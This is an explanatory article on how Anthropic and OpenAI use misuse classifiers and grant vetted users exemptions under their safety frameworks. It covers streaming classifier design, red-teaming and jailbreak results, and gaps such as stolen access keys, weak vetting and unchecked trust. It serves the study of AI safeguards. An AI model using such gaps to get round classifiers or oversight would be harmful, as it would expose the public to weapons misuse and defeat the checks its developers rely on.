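# Exemptions from misuse classifiers under AI developers' safety frameworks

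## Capability thresholds, required safeguards and classifier exemptions

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards a developer must have in place before it deploys a model with dangerous capabilities. For misuse risks, such as help with a biological weapon, a main safeguard is the misuse classifier, a separate model that scores requests and answers and blocks those that would help someone cause serious harm. These developers also grant classifier exemptions, which let people and organisations they have vetted use a model without some or all of the blocking.

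Both practices appear in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). In it, Anthropic argues that it meets its ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which sets requirements for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic lists real-time classifiers as its first measure, and adds in the same list that some customers may use models whose output those classifiers do not restrict. If a model is safe to deploy because classifiers block dangerous answers, a deployment without them needs another justification, which may not hold as the number of exempt customers grows.

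### From capability test to deployment

Under both companies' frameworks, the developer tests the model, compares the results with a threshold, applies safeguards, argues in writing that they are sufficient, and then deploys the model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, required a full round of tests for any model notably more capable than the last one fully tested. That meant a fourfold gain in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements in techniques such as fine-tuning. Testers had to allow for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and theft of the model, so they used versions without safety training. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators likewise use a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds.

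The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. A model at Critical introduces an unprecedented kind of threat, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel pathogen.

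Test results near a threshold are often ambiguous. Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model fell clearly below it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out the need for those protections, though it had not established that they were needed.

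Once a model crosses a threshold, or the developer cannot rule out that it has, the framework calls for the required safeguards and a safeguards report, in which the developer argues that they are sufficient. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument was convincing, then shared their decision with the board. In its report, OpenAI must match each route to severe harm with safeguards, describe how well they work and assess the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. In both cases, the people who judge whether the safeguards are sufficient work for the company that wants to deploy the model.

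### The layers around a model

The innermost protection is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests but is weak on its own. Anthropic acknowledged in its safeguards report that widely known universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions in a dangerous field, could defeat the refusals of most models without classifiers.

Real-time classifiers form the next layer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's original design. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes sample requests and answers for each category. The researchers then multiply the samples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks,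 and train two classifiers on the result.

One classifier checks the request. The other follows the answer as the model produces it, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the text so far:

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)

Here y = 1 means "harmful" and t₁ to tₖ are the tokens up to that point. When the estimate passes a cut-off, the system stops the answer partway through. A lower cut-off stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

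*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed the design. Its classifier judges the answer together with the request, because coded wording can look harmless when the answer is read alone. It also adds a first check that uses very little compute because it reuses the main model's computations. This check sends suspicious traffic to a stronger classifier, so a false alarm at this stage uses some extra compute without the user noticing. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported.

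These classifiers are narrow. Anthropic's first production version covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 standard covers all CBRN weapons. When Anthropic announced the protections, it also said they were not meant to block single, commonly available facts.

Offline monitoring examines stored traffic after the event. Because no user is waiting for an answer, the developer can use slower and better classifiers, but Anthropic conceded that these do not let it intervene immediately. Their results provide evidence for the last layer, account enforcement, which under OpenAI's framework can include permanent bans and referral to law enforcement.

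A classifier exemption removes all or part of the real-time layer. Anthropic's descriptions differ on how much. Its safeguards report describes models whose output the classifiers do not restrict, while *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* refers to "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions", which sounds narrower. For computer security work, approved professionals get "reduced blocking classifiers", according to the help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Some activities remain blocked even for them, including ransomware development, according to an Anthropic e-mail reproduced in Fintable (2026).

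Refusal training, offline monitoring and account enforcement can continue for an exempt user, but they do not by themselves make up for the missing classifiers. In one automated test by Sharma and colleagues, a model with classifiers refused over 95% of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same system without them. Monitoring and enforcement work only after the user has the answer. Monitoring also needs stored data, and the *Cyber Verification Program* currently lets some organisations take part with no data retention if they already had that arrangement for certain Claude models. Preventing misuse therefore depends largely on which users are exempted.

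### Why the text of a request is not enough

To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. This example comes from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post on Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. A vaccine researcher who asks how to grow more of a virus may type the same words as someone who wants the virus for an attack. Adding that she works on vaccines does not help, since an attacker can type that too. Computer security has the same problem. Companies hire testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and a tester confirming a flaw writes much the same code as a criminal trying to exploit it.

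Some blocked requests are classifier mistakes, which better training can reduce. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. After Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests in Anthropic's own tests. Users could then ask about lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. Anthropic deliberately kept virology, toxicology and molecular design behind the classifier because those subjects are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. Retraining cannot enable the classifier to distinguish a virologist from an attacker who asks the same question, because its only input is text and the difference lies in who is asking.

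An exemption relies on a check of who the user is, and that check has limits. The Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a case that reportedly involved a scientist who wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study, among other things, how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can be legitimate science. But a scientist with a real post and employer could pass an identity check whatever the purpose of the work, so vetting reduces the uncertainty about intent without removing it.

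### A vaccine laboratory seeks an exemption

In a hypothetical case, a virologist at a university laboratory developing a live vaccine asks Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic runs under ASL-3 measures, why her cultures yield so little virus and what would raise the yield. A few sentences into the model's answer, the classifier's estimate passes the cut-off and the answer stops. She rewords the question and the system blocks it again. She then reads on Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's safety filters* that the company has access controls for vetted users and that she should contact its support team.

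Anthropic's staff vet the laboratory by hand. According to the company's two reports of May 2025, they check that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security in place and has followed the usage policy. They also want an established relationship with the customer and a legitimate need that the classifiers obstruct. The laboratory's security matters because its software identifies itself to Anthropic with a secret key. Anyone who stole the key could use the exemption without passing any check, so Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked keys on black markets.

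The laboratory passes, so Anthropic lifts the classifier actions that interfered with the vaccine work. The virologist's question now gets a full answer unless the model itself declines. Anthropic continues to monitor her traffic offline. If a colleague later used the account to ask about an unrelated toxin, Anthropic could switch the classifiers back on, because it reserves the right to do so when it identifies possible misuse or use beyond the scope of the exemption.

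If the virologist had asked Fable 5 in August 2026, the system would instead have sent her question to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, and returned that model's answer. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a separate access programme that the company is setting up with the US government for professional biologists who need more than this.

### Required measures and required results

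Whether the laboratory's exemption complies with a safety framework depends on what the framework requires. A rule can require a particular measure, such as running every request to a model past the capability threshold through a misuse classifier. It can also require a result, such as keeping the risk of severe misuse low, and let the developer choose how to achieve it.

The virologist's first unfiltered question would break a rule that every request must go through a classifier, however honest she is. It would not in itself break a rule that risk must stay low, but Anthropic would have to show that vetting, monitoring and the laboratory's own security keep the risk down about as well as the classifier did. The number of exempt users would also matter, because each additional organisation might misuse its access or lose its key.

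For the security of its own systems, OpenAI's framework lists practices that the company will require for High models, such as multi-factor authentication for employees. For misuse, it instead requires a result: safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. An appendix gives examples of safeguards, including automatic blocking of unsafe requests, but OpenAI cautions that they are not a definitive checklist. This wording does not oblige OpenAI to run a classifier on every user's traffic, although the company must conclude that all its safeguards together are enough.

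The ASL-3 Deployment Standard, as it stood in May 2025, is harder to classify because it requires both a result and particular measures. Overall, Anthropic's measures must make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Several of the standard's seven criteria then call for measures, such as a series of defensive layers, tests by people who try to break them, and a process for monitoring. The criterion on layers does not mention real-time classifiers, which Anthropic itself chose to use. The criterion on testing also requires a result, since the tests must show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from "generally accessible" systems. Another criterion allows Anthropic to share a less restricted model with trusted users if other controls give equivalent assurance. An exemption is therefore not automatically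 a breach, and any dispute would be about the evidence that the replacement controls are as good as the classifier.

That evidence is hard for an outsider to judge. An auditor with access to the logs could determine whether a classifier had run on a given request, but whether the remaining risk is acceptable is much more a matter of opinion. Anthropic wrote in its safeguards report that it was not yet feasible to make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophic harm by this route.

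## 2023 and 2024: the first rules for sharing less restricted models

The criterion that lets Anthropic relax safeguards for trusted users dates from October 2024. The company's first policy, published in September 2023, had a narrower rule, headed "Tiered access", which confined the sharing of less restricted models to "limited cases" and "a select group of vetted users" (Anthropic, 2023). The 2024 rewrite dropped both phrases and did not otherwise limit the number of cases or users, but it required Anthropic to show that the replacement controls work equally well. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had no separate rule for trusted users. It relied on a score for the risk left after safeguards, which is hard to apply when some users have fewer safeguards than others.

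### Tiered access in the 2023 policy

The clause was a plan for later models, because Anthropic rated its model at the time, Claude 2, as ASL-2 and had no model that needed ASL-3 measures. Anthropic required the group to be small and vetted, and the use to be legitimate, beneficial and one "that cannot be separated from dangerous capabilities". It also had to be able to grant access safely and with sufficient oversight. In its example, a small group of vetted cancer researchers might receive potentially harmful biology capabilities if their organisations committed to strong security and internal controls.

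The condition about inseparable uses would have excluded many applicants, such as a laboratory that wanted help with statistics and could use the ordinary model. A laboratory growing a virus for a vaccine could have met the condition, because its work could not avoid the dangerous subject. Anthropic's staff still asked about need when they vetted customers in May 2025, although the policy no longer required it by then.

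It is less clear whether the 2023 clause allowed Anthropic to switch off classifiers. The clause mentions making capable models available but does not mention removing safeguards. In the same list of ASL-3 measures, Anthropic called for classifiers or similar tools to detect attempts at catastrophic misuse, and for storing requests and answers for at least 30 days. These measures also added to the ASL-2 ones, which already included a classifier. A footnote allowed Anthropic to consider disabling that classifier in a very limited number of cases, but only for extremely low-risk uses that actively involved its own staff, which would hardly include research on dangerous pathogens.

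On a strict reading, a tiered-access user would have received a more capable model with its classifiers still running. On a looser reading, the clause was an exception to the other measures. A classifier that reported suspicious requests without blocking them might have satisfied both readings, because the 2023 text called for detection and lower risk but did not require the system to stop every harmful answer.

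The rules on red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, conflicted more sharply with sharing less restricted models. Anthropic's 2023 policy required that world-class experts attack "the deployment" and fail to obtain information that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. Each form of access, such as a service for fine-tuning the model, had to pass. A version designed to give vetted biologists dangerous information would also give it to the red-teamers, so it would fail. The policy had no exception to this test for tiered access.

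### The trusted-user criterion

Anthropic (2024) resolved the conflict by writing a separate criterion for trusted users. The company must satisfy this and six other criteria to meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, so it does not meet the standard if an exemption fails this criterion. The wording stayed the same in version 2.1 (March 2025) and version 2.2 (May 2025), the latter issued shortly before Anthropic first claimed to have met the standard.

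To meet the criterion, Anthropic must set rules for when trusted users may receive "a version of the model with reduced safeguards" and demonstrate that "an alternative set of controls will provide equivalent levels of assurance".

The first part settles the doubt about the 2023 clause, since "reduced safeguards" plainly includes a missing classifier. But it leaves the criteria to Anthropic, which could limit eligibility to a few laboratories with an unavoidable need or admit any business that passes a background check. The policy also does not require Anthropic to publish the criteria.

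For the second part, Anthropic names five controls that could make up a sufficient combination:

- User vetting establishes who is asking for access and whether they have a good reason.
- Secure access controls keep other people from using the trusted user's account.
- Monitoring looks for signs of misuse in the user's requests and the model's answers.
- Log retention preserves the records that monitors and investigators need.
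- Incident response protocols set out what staff do when they find misuse, such as cutting off access.

The word "could" means that these measures are examples, so Anthropic may leave one out or add another as long as the combination gives equivalent assurance. Vetting and access controls have to take over most of the classifier's preventive work, because the other three measures come too late to stop a harmful answer.

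The criterion does not specify what the new level of assurance must be equivalent to. It most naturally means that the replacement controls must give as much confidence as the safeguard they replace, but this could be tested in two ways. The first compares a virologist without a classifier to the same virologist with one, so the added controls must offset the risk created by removing the classifier. The second compares the vetted virologist without a classifier to an anonymous member of the public with one. This test is much easier to pass, because Anthropic could argue that a known scientist at a reputable laboratory is the safer user from the start.

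If Anthropic cannot put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, the policy lets it use temporary measures that give the same level of assurance "as the relevant ASL-3 Standard". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve these measures and share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. The policy sets no such explicit benchmark for trusted users' exemptions and no end date, although Anthropic must re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards as a whole at least once a year.

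Outside review adds little on this point. Anthropic promised to commission a third-party review roughly every year, but limited it to procedural compliance and excluded "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written criteria and made a case for equivalence, but would not assess whether the case was right.

### What happened to the limiting language

In its 2024 changelog, Anthropic describes the new rule as a clarification and explains that the standard now allows different levels of safeguards in different settings. It does not mention removing the phrases "limited cases" and "select group". The change fits Anthropic's wider announced aim of making its ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive and more focused on outcomes.

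Similar phrases remain elsewhere in the document but do not limit ASL-3 exemptions. Anthropic kept the reference to "a very limited number of use cases" in its ASL-2 standard, but moved it to the rules on fine-tuning products. Anthropic also wrote that it would consider "tiered access controls" for cyber operations, which had no capability threshold at the time.

Replacing a limit on numbers with a standard of proof has some merit. The 2023 clause called for safety and sufficient oversight but did not require Anthropic to demonstrate either, and "select group" is vague enough that it could cover many users. If the replacement controls really were equivalent for all exempt users, their number would not matter.

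Vetting sometimes fails, and the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of exempt organisations. Suppose each organisation independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing its access. The chance that at least one of n organisations does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for ten organisations and 63% for a thousand. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a demonstration made for a handful of customers does not apply to a large programme. Apart from the yearly re-approval, the policy does not require Anthropic to repeat the demonstration as the group grows.

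In version 2.2, Anthropic also used the number of users to explain why ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It wrote in the changelog that its scenarios for CBRN weapons involve "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models", which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. It therefore concluded that the few employees capable of theft made no significant difference to the risk. By the same reasoning, exempting a few laboratories would add little risk, but a very large exemption programme could add a great deal. Anthropic did not apply the argument to trusted users, and left the criterion for them unchanged. It has since rewritten the whole policy, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

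### Which systems the attack tests cover

The same rewrite narrowed the red-teaming criterion, which in 2023 had covered every deployment. Anthropic now had to show that attackers were highly unlikely to succeed consistently against "generally accessible systems". For internal use, safety testing and trusted users, a combination of access controls and monitoring replaced this requirement, according to the changelog.

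A small addition to a footnote follows the same logic. In 2023 Anthropic warned that a model might be unable to pass red-teaming if the company offered unmoderated fine-tuning, because users could train away the safeguards. In 2024 it kept the warning but limited it to fine-tuning by "untrusted users".

Anthropic therefore does not have to show that an attacker would fail against a version without classifiers. The case for that version rests mainly on the trusted-user criterion. The criteria on threat modelling and rapid remediation still help, because they refer to "the deployed system" without the same restriction. Anthropic should, for instance, consider what a thief could do with an exempt customer's key. But the trusted-user criterion does not require the company to test its replacement controls by attacking them, for example by having someone pose as a laboratory and apply for access.

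The policy does not define "generally accessible". The term clearly covers a model that anyone can sign up to use, and not one shared with three named laboratories, but it is unclear whether it covers a programme that admits thousands of applicants after a short online check. If it did, the red-teaming test would apply, and a version that answers dangerous questions would probably fail. The phrase might therefore indirectly limit the size of a programme, but Anthropic gives no threshold.

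### Employees as users

Anthropic's deployment standards also apply to its own staff. The 2023 policy extended automated detection to internal use, and Anthropic committed to logging that use for at least 30 days and monitoring it for abnormal activity. In the later versions, Anthropic defines deployment standards as measures for safe use by both customers and employees.

A developer needs to exempt its staff from some safeguards. Anthropic's researchers could not run their capability tests if every request had to pass through every safeguard, so keeping unguarded versions of its models inside the company does not mean that Anthropic has ignored its framework.

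Customers are harder to oversee than staff, though the changelog puts both under the same rule. An employer can supervise its staff and control the computers they use. With an outside laboratory, Anthropic depends much more on what the laboratory tells it and on the traffic that reaches Anthropic's servers. It is even further removed from customers who use the model through another company's cloud service. The seventh criterion covers this by requiring Anthropic to document how its models will meet the other six criteria in a partner's environment.

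### OpenAI's score after mitigation

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI (2023) rated models on a four-level scale, from low to critical, in each of four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI ran the same evaluations before and after it applied safeguards, which the framework calls "mitigations". The versions tested before mitigation included some fine-tuned for the misuse in question.

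OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was "medium" or below. It could continue developing a model that scored "high", but not one that scored "critical". For CBRN threats, a model scored "medium" if it gave experts meaningfully better help with a known threat. It scored "high" if it gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat.

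In a note on the deployment rule, OpenAI said that restricting deployment to trusted parties could be an effective mitigation. The definitions partly support this. A model that only established experts can use cannot help a novice build a weapon, so its effect is closer to medium than high. OpenAI considered the risk from experts limited, partly because they have reputations to lose. But restricting access to experts does not reduce the danger that an expert will develop a new threat, so OpenAI would also have to trust the particular people it gave access to.

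The evaluations could not measure that trust. They compared versions of a model, and a model without classifiers gives the same test answers whether OpenAI plans to offer it to ten vetted laboratories or to everyone. To lower the score because of vetting, OpenAI would have had to add a judgement about the users to the test results, and the framework did not explain how to do that.

The difficulty grows when a developer offers two versions at once. Suppose the public version has classifiers and scores medium, while a version for vetted biologists has none and scores high. If OpenAI applied the higher score, it could not release the biologists' version, even with careful vetting. If it scored only the public version, the rule would not cover the biologists' version. Averaging across users would not solve the problem, because with millions of people using the public version, the average could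 stay low even if a small group had dangerous access. Each group needs its own assessment, as Anthropic's separate criterion provides.

The rule also depended on good faith in choosing which version to score. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the beta framework but observed that it relied on OpenAI "honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics".

OpenAI's next account of its framework, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025), divided the company's mitigations into containment, which limits the risks of possessing a model, and deployment mitigations, which include refusals, monitoring and enforcement. It listed "restricting access to trusted users" under containment, although OpenAI's 2023 note had presented the same measure as a way to make deployment acceptable.

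The term "containment" does not describe a classifier exemption well, though it reasonably describes keeping an unreleased model within a small group. An exempt customer sends requests to the developer's servers and never possesses the model, so the risk comes from use. Treating trusted access as containment also leaves out that vetting has to make up for a missing deployment safeguard. OpenAI still applied the "medium" rule at that point and planned to publish a revised framework later that year.

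## April 2025: OpenAI accepts trust in users as a safeguard

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI dropped its "medium" rule and stopped scoring each model a second time with its safeguards on, a method it now called "flawed". Instead, it lists the ways someone could cause severe harm with a model and looks for an adequate safeguard against each. One safeguard it accepts is trust that the people who get access will not misuse the model. A classifier exemption can therefore meet the framework's requirement. Unlike Anthropic's equivalent-assurance test, the framework does not require OpenAI to show that vetting works as well as the missing classifier.

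### One or more of three claims

The safeguards report lists safeguards for each plausible route to severe harm, such as a novice using the model to grow a known pathogen. For each safeguard, OpenAI also picks a way to measure how well it works and a minimum result, which the company calls an efficacy threshold.

For misuse, OpenAI can show that its safeguards are sufficient by establishing that "one or more" of three claims adequately addresses every plausible known route:

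- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, for example because it refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- **Usage monitoring:** the model may give harmful help, but monitors stop or catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- **Trust-based access:** the people who gain access will not use the model in a way that creates the risk OpenAI is worried about.

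If R, M and T stand for the three claims and v for a route to harm, the condition is:

for every v: R(v) or M(v) or T(v)

Because the condition uses "or", trust-based access can cover a route by itself if the case for it is strong enough. An "and" would rule out most exemptions, because a model that answers dangerous questions is not robust in OpenAI's sense.

If OpenAI exempted the university virologist who wants to grow more virus for a vaccine, a member of her laboratory might misuse the exemption. OpenAI could address that risk by vetting the laboratory. An outsider might also steal the laboratory's key. The claim about trust covers everyone who gains access, including a thief, so OpenAI would need to show either that the laboratory can keep thieves out or that monitors would catch them. For members of the public, who use the ordinary version, OpenAI could rely on robustness.

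At High capability in biology, OpenAI requires misuse safeguards "before external deployment", and it has a similar rule for cybersecurity. Its own biologists can therefore use a model that lacks these safeguards without OpenAI having to establish any of the three claims, although the company must still protect the model against theft. Giving an outside laboratory access presumably counts as external deployment, even if the laboratory is the only customer. Unlike OpenAI's rule, Anthropic's deployment standards also cover use by the company's own staff.

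An exemption added after launch might need a new assessment. OpenAI reassesses a model when a significant change in deployment conditions means the existing safeguards report no longer reasonably applies. Its examples are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the model's weights and adding significant features. Turning off a classifier for certain customers seems comparable, but OpenAI does not list it. It also does not say whether an increase from ten exempt laboratories to a thousand would count.

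### What would count as evidence of trust

In an appendix, OpenAI suggests safeguards that could support each claim and ways to test them. The main ones are:

| Claim | Suggested safeguards | Suggested evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Refusal training; removing dangerous knowledge from the training data; training against jailbreaks | Red-teaming that measures success against resources spent; frequency of jailbreaks in past deployments; jailbreak bounties and benchmarks |
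| Usage monitoring | Automatic blocking; human investigation; bans; contact with law enforcement | Red-teaming of each detection and review step; speed and past performance of human reviewers; time taken to fix a new jailbreak; testers' success in opening accounts undetected |
| Trust-based access | Established customer relationships; identity checks; special usage policies; limits on the rate of requests; gradual widening of access | Gradual widening of access, with careful monitoring for abuse |

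OpenAI classes automatic blocking by misuse classifiers as part of usage monitoring. Exempting a user from a classifier therefore weakens the case for usage monitoring as a safeguard, though human investigation and bans can continue.

The evidence for trust is much weaker than the evidence for the other safeguards. Gradually widening access is both a safeguard and the only suggested test of whether the safeguards work. OpenAI would admit a few users, watch for abuse and admit more if it found none. This is a sensible way to find common, fixable problems, but it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes because the first failure might be the severe harm itself.

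A clean record is also limited evidence that misuse is rare. If n organisations have had access and none has misused it, the true misuse rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, or 3% for a hundred laboratories. At that rate, about 30 laboratories in a programme of a thousand would misuse their access. This illustrative calculation assumes that monitors notice all misuse and that later applicants resemble the first ones, so the real rate could be higher.

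OpenAI could test its vetting more directly, for example by having a red team apply with false credentials. This could show how easily a dishonest applicant gets access, though no test can establish what an honest applicant will do with that access two years later. The suggested test in which people try to open accounts undetected is similar, but OpenAI lists it as evidence about monitoring.

The appendix's lists are only illustrative, so OpenAI can still run such tests and has not committed to any of the listed ones, including the test it suggests for trust.

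### Who decides that the evidence is enough

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal OpenAI panel, reviews the safeguards report alongside the model's capabilities and the threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. It also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose additional safeguards or different conditions, which could include limiting access to vetted users.

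The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept residual risk. The same person appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the framework's provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They concluded that the framework lets the chief executive reject or bypass the Safety Advisory Group's advice and guarantees no mitigation practice. The first finding follows directly from OpenAI's text, but the second rests partly on the observation that the framework is materially just a PDF file, which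 is true of any voluntary policy.

These arrangements matter more for trust than for robustness. An outside team can attack a classifier and publish how often the attacks succeed, but it would be much harder for outsiders to check whether a group of unnamed customers deserves trust. OpenAI also arranges outside tests of safeguards only when it considers them warranted and good testers are available. The case for an exemption therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own judgement.

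### Special access for life scientists

OpenAI announced its plans for biologists in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025), before it had a model at High. The public would get high-level explanations without the detail a novice would need, while vetted institutions would get "maximally helpful models" for work such as developing diagnostics and countermeasures. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that safeguards for a High model would "bar users from gaining expert capabilities", which fits the plan only if "users" means the public.

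The first launch that OpenAI treated as High in biology was ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, in July 2025. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the system had reached the threshold and acted as a precaution. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the launch, divides sensitive biology into three main categories:

- Biological weaponization covers help that is unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as hiding an order for DNA from the supplier's safety screening.
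- High-risk dual-use biology covers help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification, propagation, stabilisation or operational deployment of a self-replicating agent, including for vaccines.
- Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work.

OpenAI trained the ordinary version to refuse all requests for weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable help with dual-use topics. It also ran two classifiers alongside the model. A fast one picks out anything related to biology and passes it to a slower one, a reasoning model, which assigns the answer to a category and determines whether the user may see it.

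OpenAI was also building a trusted access programme for customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences. Participants would get a partial exemption: the system would answer their dual-use questions in detail but still block requests for help with weaponization. The virologist's question about virus yield concerns propagation, so only the less restricted version would answer it in detail. If she asked how to hide a DNA order from screening, both versions should refuse.

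The remaining protection depends on telling weaponization apart from dual-use research. The slower classifier caught about 84% of the content it should have flagged when OpenAI tested it on deliberately difficult examples. But the test grouped weaponization with high-risk dual-use content and measured how well the classifier separated both from other biology. The result does not show how often the classifier would mistake weaponization for the kind of research an exempt customer may ask about.

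GPT-5 followed in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company treated the version that reasons before answering as High in biology and planned to offer less restricted forms of that model and a smaller version of it through the same programme. The programme was by then called the Life Science Research Special Access Program.

OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is open only to select institutions with service agreements, according to the company's help page of the same name. Independent researchers and laboratories without a contract apparently cannot apply. Eligible institutions apply through their OpenAI account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and how they plan to use the model, and continues to monitor them after granting access. It calls the programme "limited" but does not give the number of participants.

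Vetting an exempt institution also doesn't vet each of the scientists who write the questions. OpenAI faced a similar difficulty with GPT-5, the first model treated as High in biology that it offered through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own software. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it can be hard to tell whether a harmful request comes from the developer or from one of the developer's users. It introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

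### How special access figured in the safety case

The system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 each summarise an internal safeguards report, and neither uses trust-based access as one of its main claims. OpenAI relied instead on robustness, enforcement (detecting misuse and responding before it causes severe harm) and "access control". Here, access control means security measures against the theft of a version of the model trained to be helpful without refusing, not the vetting of customers.

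OpenAI instead lists special access among the remaining risks. It acknowledged that the system's overall safety would depend in part on how well the programme worked, including the participants' own safety and security controls. It judged the risk minimal because of the programme's strict access conditions and vetting.

This treats a planned exemption as a minor gap in otherwise secure safeguards, which may be fair if the programme is small. But the framework calls for an assessment of each route to harm. The robustness claim does not hold when an exempt laboratory asks dual-use questions, because OpenAI deliberately lets the model answer them. Protection against misuse by that route therefore has to depend on monitoring, trust or both, and OpenAI published only a brief assertion that its vetting is good enough. The internal report may contain more, since OpenAI withheld details that could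 help attackers.

OpenAI supported its other claims with much more evidence. For ChatGPT agent, it recruited 16 experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates, who made 179 submissions. Sixteen exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and it either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was permissible. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found seven universal attacks, which OpenAI then patched. OpenAI also tested enforcement by sending two days of red-team traffic through its review process, and staff banned the accounts. It did not report a comparable test of its vetting. The programme had not yet opened, so OpenAI had no record of participants' behaviour, but it could have tested the application process with fake applicants.

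Two parts of OpenAI's threat model make careful vetting especially important. First, OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questions, which gives monitors time to notice. But a vaccine researcher also asks about viruses for months, so persistence is a much weaker warning sign in an exempt account. Second, OpenAI considered the danger that a model could directly help experts create, modify and deploy known biological threats. As under the 2023 framework, giving access only to experts does not reduce that danger, so OpenAI has to rely on the applicant's intentions and the institution's supervision.

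In tests of GPT-5, nineteen red-teamers with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks through the API and reported 46 possible ones. Only three reports contained specific information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a biological weapon, and OpenAI concluded that the classifier that screens the model's answers would have blocked all three. An exemption relaxes that classifier for dual-use content.

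NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the safeguards for ChatGPT agent as a model for other developers. NTI's *Risky Business* nevertheless asked what vetting would ensure that qualified researchers received access while security remained strong. OpenAI's help page lists the factors the company considers but doesn't state the standard an applicant must meet.

The question became more pressing in 2026, when OpenAI trained a biology model not to refuse sophisticated questions and described trusted access as "the primary safeguard" in *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*.

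### The missing level of assurance

OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimising risk in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its announcement of version 2. The procedure is more detailed than in the previous version, since OpenAI must now assess each safeguard separately. Whether the requirement is stronger depends on how effective each safeguard must be, and OpenAI did not publish any efficacy thresholds.

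The AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman's main criticism in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* was that OpenAI gave no indication of how sure it had to be. "Sufficiently minimize" would be an appropriate goal for any dangerous capability, so the phrase does not specify what High requires. He did not object to the three claims and thought the suggested ways of preventing misuse were valid. He thought the earlier approach had been deeply confused, because safeguards can pass an ordinary capability test and still fail against a jailbreak. He also doubted, without offering a specific case, that the advisory group or the board would successfully oppose the company's leadership.

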